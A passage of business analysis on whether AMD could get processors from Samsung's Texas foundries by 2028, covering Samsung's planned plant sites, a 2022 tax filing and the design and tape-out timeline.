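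AMD therefore faced a busier seller than it would have in late 2025. Samsung has plenty of land for expansion, but sites without plants can't supply AMD in 2028. Michael Jones, a senior vice president at its American subsidiary, said that it had secured sites for 11 plants in Texas, including the existing ones, and promised further announcements. The number matches a 2022 tax application in which Samsung outlined spending of up to $192.1 billion over 20 years and said that the plans were not final.

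AMD had worked to secure supplies for its growth, so it had less reason than in the spring to rush into a poor foundry deal.

The companies may still have agreed on more than they have published. A processor order could be too small to require a stock-exchange filing, and AMD could begin design work with Samsung's files before signing a production contract, as it probably would have had to. If a layout takes nine to twelve months, a tape-out by June 2027 requires starting between June and September 2026, before Su's October visit. If AMD's engineers were not already designing for Samsung when Su declined to discuss progress, the first half of 2028 is too early.
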